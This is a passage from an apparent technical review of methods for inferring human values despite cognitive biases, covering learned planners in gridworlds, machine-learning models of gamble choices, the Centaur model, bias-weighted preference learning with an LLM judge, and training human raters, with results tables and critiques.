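*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn a person's planner, including her biases. The program uses a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and gives the probability of each move. The network's structure imitates the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation, but training can change how it plans. If the rewards are known, the program can adjust the network until its predictions match the person's moves. Once the network is trained, the program can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

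Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone cannot determine both the planner and the rewards, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. In both settings they tried, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations.

- **Some rewards known.** The program received 7,000 examples of behavior along with the true rewards and used them to train the network. It then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 further examples.
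- **Near-optimality assumed.** The program received 8,000 examples without any rewards. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the real examples. The optimal starting point favors explanations in which people roughly get what they want. Without it, a system that used the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum.

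The simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Each had one of five biases: two forms of hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, and overconfidence or underconfidence about where a move would lead. Some always took the move that looked best to them, while others chose with some randomness. The table shows the true reward a system earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the five biases.

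| Human model | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.4 | 55.1 |
| Network that assumes noisily rational choice | 74.8 | 83.6 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.5 | 92.7 |
| Network that starts from near-optimality | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 95.3 | 56.0 |

For noisy demonstrators, learning from known rewards scored nine points higher than the better of the two fixed assumptions. For demonstrators without noise, learning gained almost nothing over assuming optimal choice. With these noiseless demonstrators, the exact planner, which solves the planning problem instead of approximating it with a network, scored nine points higher than the learned planners, even though it did not account for the bias. Approximate planning therefore lowered scores more than the wrong assumption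 did.

When the demonstrator is unbiased, there is no bias to learn, so the gap between the exact planner and the network shows the loss from approximation alone. The exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. One likely reason for the gap is that the network runs only ten rounds of calculation, and each round spreads information about a reward roughly one square further. On a large grid with walls, some rewards are too far away for the network to plan for them properly.

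Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true of demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner did very badly with most of the noisy ones, and real people are noisy. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have made the comparison fairer, but they reported no results for one. Their experiments therefore don't show that assuming a planner is better in general. The results do support a compromise they recommend, combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

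Later work has developed both halves of that compromise. *Supervised Reward Inference* continues to use known rewards, while Chan and colleagues used exact calculations with hand-written biases. Both still assume that people plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task, and the poor transfer of many bias parameters suggests that their concern is justified.

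### Letting data correct the theory

Choices between gambles avoid the planning problem, so researchers can use them to test flexible models without an approximate planner. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, while the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. They trained models on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on about 1,000 others.

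The models predicted how often people chose each gamble. According to the documentation for the public dataset, *choices13k*, each person faced a pair five times, and the researchers averaged the choice frequencies over people. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble people chose more often.

| Model | What it can learn | Correct on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How people value amounts of money | 81.41% |
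| Prospect theory | The same, plus how they weight probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each, and when each applies | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any smooth relation between the gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network was right on about 25 more pairs per thousand than prospect theory. Much of the improvement came from letting the value of an outcome depend on what the other gamble offered. Prospect theory values each gamble separately, so no choice of its parameters can capture that dependence.

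The mixture of theories does nearly as well and is easier to interpret. It has two value functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss averse. It also has two probability curves, one that is accurate and one that overweights small probabilities. A network takes both gambles as input and sets the weight on each function and curve, mainly according to the size and spread of the outcomes. The model also gives a fixed probability to choosing a gamble whose outcomes are all worse than the other's. The model's success fits the evidence that loss aversion depends on the bets on offer, and suggests that a menu of biases should specify when each bias applies as well as how large it is.

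But flexible models need a lot of data. Theories written by researchers predicted better than the machine-learning models when there were only as many problems as in earlier experiments. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, reported similar results from an open competition. Teams could train their models on 210 choice problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones.

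The competition scored each model by how many people's choices would have to be averaged to predict the next person's choices better than the model did. The winner, which combined machine learning with behavioral theory, scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry without behavioral theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

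BEAST, the theory that helped most, models how people choose instead of listing biases. It assumes that they combine an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with a few mental samples of what might happen. On gambles where people received no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. When the organizers removed BEAST's numerical forecasts from the winning method and kept only features based on qualitative tendencies, the method's predictions got worse, so machine learning still needed a working formula.

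Theory may improve predictions even when data are plentiful, although the results of Peterson and colleagues might suggest that it is only a substitute for data. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that their combined model predicted better on two large datasets than neural networks trained on extensive data, and that it generalized well to experimental settings it had not seen. This supports the judgment in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) that machine learning predicts human decisions better when there is enough data, but that psychological theory is likely to improve it further.

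### A model trained on many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended this approach beyond gambles. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict those choices, and called the resulting model Centaur.

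Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 64%. The average loss was 0.56 (57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 (56%) for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

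In one of the harder tests, Centaur, whose training data included a task about spaceships searching for treasure, also predicted choices well when the story was about magic carpets. Its log loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialized model. In another, its log loss was 0.42 on a task with three options, although its training data had included similar tasks only with two options or more than three.

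There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. In the main tests, Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one, which is easier than predicting behavior from the start. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices, and these resembled human ones, but they describe this test for only three kinds of task. In the task with three options, the specialized model's log loss was 0.98, equivalent to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 38%. Guessing would give it 33%, so beating the specialized model is weak evidence that Centaur predicts well.

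Centaur's results are weakest on logical reasoning, which was deliberately left out of the training data. It predicted people's answers better than Llama did, with a log loss of 1.65 compared with 1.92, but still not well. A log loss of 1.65 is equivalent to giving the chosen answer a probability of 19%, and guessing evenly among five answers would give 20%.

A learner could try using Centaur as its human model. The learner could describe a candidate reward function in words, such as "the café is worth 10 points and the donut shop 6", and check the probability Centaur assigns to the person's actual choice. Designers would have to test this carefully, because people may pursue points in an experiment differently from things they want in their own lives.

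### Why good predictions do not identify mistakes

None of these predictive models determines which choices are mistakes. The mixture of theories can predict how often people will choose a gamble that is worse in every respect, but calling that choice a mistake also requires assuming that people want more money.

Choosing the human model that predicts best can even mean choosing the one that infers values worst. Shah and colleagues tested how well their methods predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same. The network that had not started from optimal planning predicted the most moves, 72.4%, but a system acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted just 25.7% of the moves, but a system acting on its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. The prediction scores exaggerate the contrast because several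 moves are often equally good and the demonstrator can take only one.

Predictive models are therefore most useful for finding what a menu leaves out. If a flexible model predicts certain choices much better than a model built from the menu, the designer can examine those choices and consider adding a bias or a condition.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A learner may not need to know exactly how a bias works if it can recognize the choices that the bias has affected. Horter and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons of language model answers. A second language model acts as a judge and gives each comparison a score D between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that bias affected the answer the person chose. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

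β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the score at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. On CogBias, the larger of their two datasets, they used θ = 0.40 and k = 30. A comparison with a score of 0.3 has a β of 0.95, while one with a score of 0.5 has a β of only 0.05. When the two answers have equal rewards, the first comparison changes the reward model about 20 times as much as the second.

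Suppose four people compare a correct answer with a biased one, and three prefer the biased answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the learner gives the biased answer a reward 1.1 higher than the correct one. If the judge gives the three biased choices a score of 0.5 and the correct choice a score of 0.3, the learner puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6. But if the judge swaps the two scores, the biased answer is ahead by about 4.9, so a bad judge can make the error much larger.

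Lowering β equally for every comparison would not change which answer is ahead. Horter and colleagues confirmed this by training models with several fixed values of β and with random ones, all of which did about as badly as β = 1. Other researchers had varied β with people's expertise or with signs that a comparison was difficult, such as the time spent on it. In Horter and colleagues' tests on the smaller dataset, BRU, using a score for the situation alone left accuracy near the level of standard training. The judge therefore needs to look at which answer the person chose.

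On CogBias, a model trained with the adjusted β picked the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.8% after standard training on the same labels. The results depended on how many labels were biased.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct after standard training | Correct with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
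| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Training with the method also raised a second language model's score from 45.8% to 60.0%. On BRU, it did far better than standard training, but the test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The gains came mostly from biases that the judge could recognize. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than after standard training. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the share was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues found it encouraging that even these poor judges did not make performance worse, but standard training had already reduced accuracy to about 2%, so on average it could hardly fall further. A test with mostly correct labels would better show how much harm a poor judge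 can do.

The labels were also simulated, and each comparison paired a known right answer with a biased one. Real comparisons are rarely so clear, because a person may prefer an answer for a mixture of good and bad reasons, or both answers may be biased.

The method also relies on a list of biases more than it first appears to. On CogBias, the researchers checked the judge on 20 labeled examples of each named bias and reversed its scores for biases where it tended to misidentify the biased answer. To do the same with real feedback, a designer would need to know which bias each comparison might involve and have some labeled examples of it, so they couldn't check the judge this way on a bias they hadn't named.

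Lowering β makes a comparison count for less but never reverses it. If everyone preferred the biased answer, the learner would still rank that answer higher, however low β was. A learner with a correct model of the bias might recover people's values from the same choices, because it could work out how strongly the bias would have influenced them. Downweighting therefore works best when some people avoid the bias and the judge can tell who they are. The judge also decides what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and argue that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

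### Changing the question or training the respondent

Designers can also keep the human model as it is and try to get people to choose the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in three studies, using short recordings of a vehicle moving around a grid.

People judging the recordings can apply different standards to an unfinished journey, a problem that has little to do with catalogued biases. Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On the first path, it makes three moves and collects two coins, but ends up nine moves away. On the second, it makes three moves straight toward the goal. The first path has the better score so far, −1 compared with −3. But if the vehicle then goes straight to the goal, the first path totals 40 and the second 44.

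Most systems assume that people compare the scores so far. Someone who correctly prefers the second path because it is a better way to reach the goal will mislead such a system. Another model of human choice assumes that people compare regret, which is how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions. If 44 is the best possible total, the first path has a regret of 4 and the second has none.

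In one experiment, 39 people saw each path's score, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but the choices of people who saw them fit the corresponding model significantly better. The learner also found reward functions that led to near-optimal driving more often when it learned from these people's choices. With the most data, though, it did as well learning from people who saw neither number as from people who saw the scores. This is a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.

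In another experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught people to calculate either scores or regret and gave them practice with feedback. Both kinds of training made choices fit the intended model better. Regret training also improved the inferred rewards, but score training led to comparatively poor ones. Getting people to follow the assumed rule is therefore not enough if their choices then give the learner too little information about rewards.

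The effect of training also did not always carry over to a new task. When people learned the rule with the delivery vehicle and then compared the paths of a spaceship with different rewards, training in scores still worked but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning about regret and then a new task tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question takes much less effort. It also increased agreement with the intended model, but the effects were significant only for some models in some settings.

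In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what each outcome was worth. This let them check the inferred rewards, but the experiments don't show that training leaves people's own values unchanged. Someone who learns to judge chatbot answers by a checklist may apply it consistently and stop reporting what she likes about them. The experiments also did not address loss aversion or other attitudes to risk, although the researchers think similar methods might work for these.

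A designer can combine these methods, for example by rewording a question and then downweighting the answers that still look biased. The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about mistakes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | Many examples of behavior with the correct reward functions | People make the same mistakes in similar tasks | Approximate planning costs more than the bias, or people err differently in the new task |
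| Learn the planner and rewards together | Behavior in many similar tasks, and simulated optimal planners to start from | People come close to getting what they want | It interprets large, consistent mistakes as values |
| Combine theory with machine learning | Thousands of choice problems, or a few hundred and a good theory | Nothing, since it predicts mistakes and sensible choices alike | It predicts choices accurately while the designer misreads the values behind them |
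| Lower β for suspect comparisons | A judge that recognizes bias, and examples with known answers to check it | Some people avoid the bias, and the judge can tell which choices it affected | The judge misses the bias or gets it backward, or nearly everyone shares it |
| Change the question or train the respondent | Control over the interface, and people's time | People can follow the assumed rule without changing what they value | The training doesn't carry over, or following the rule doesn't improve the inferred rewards |
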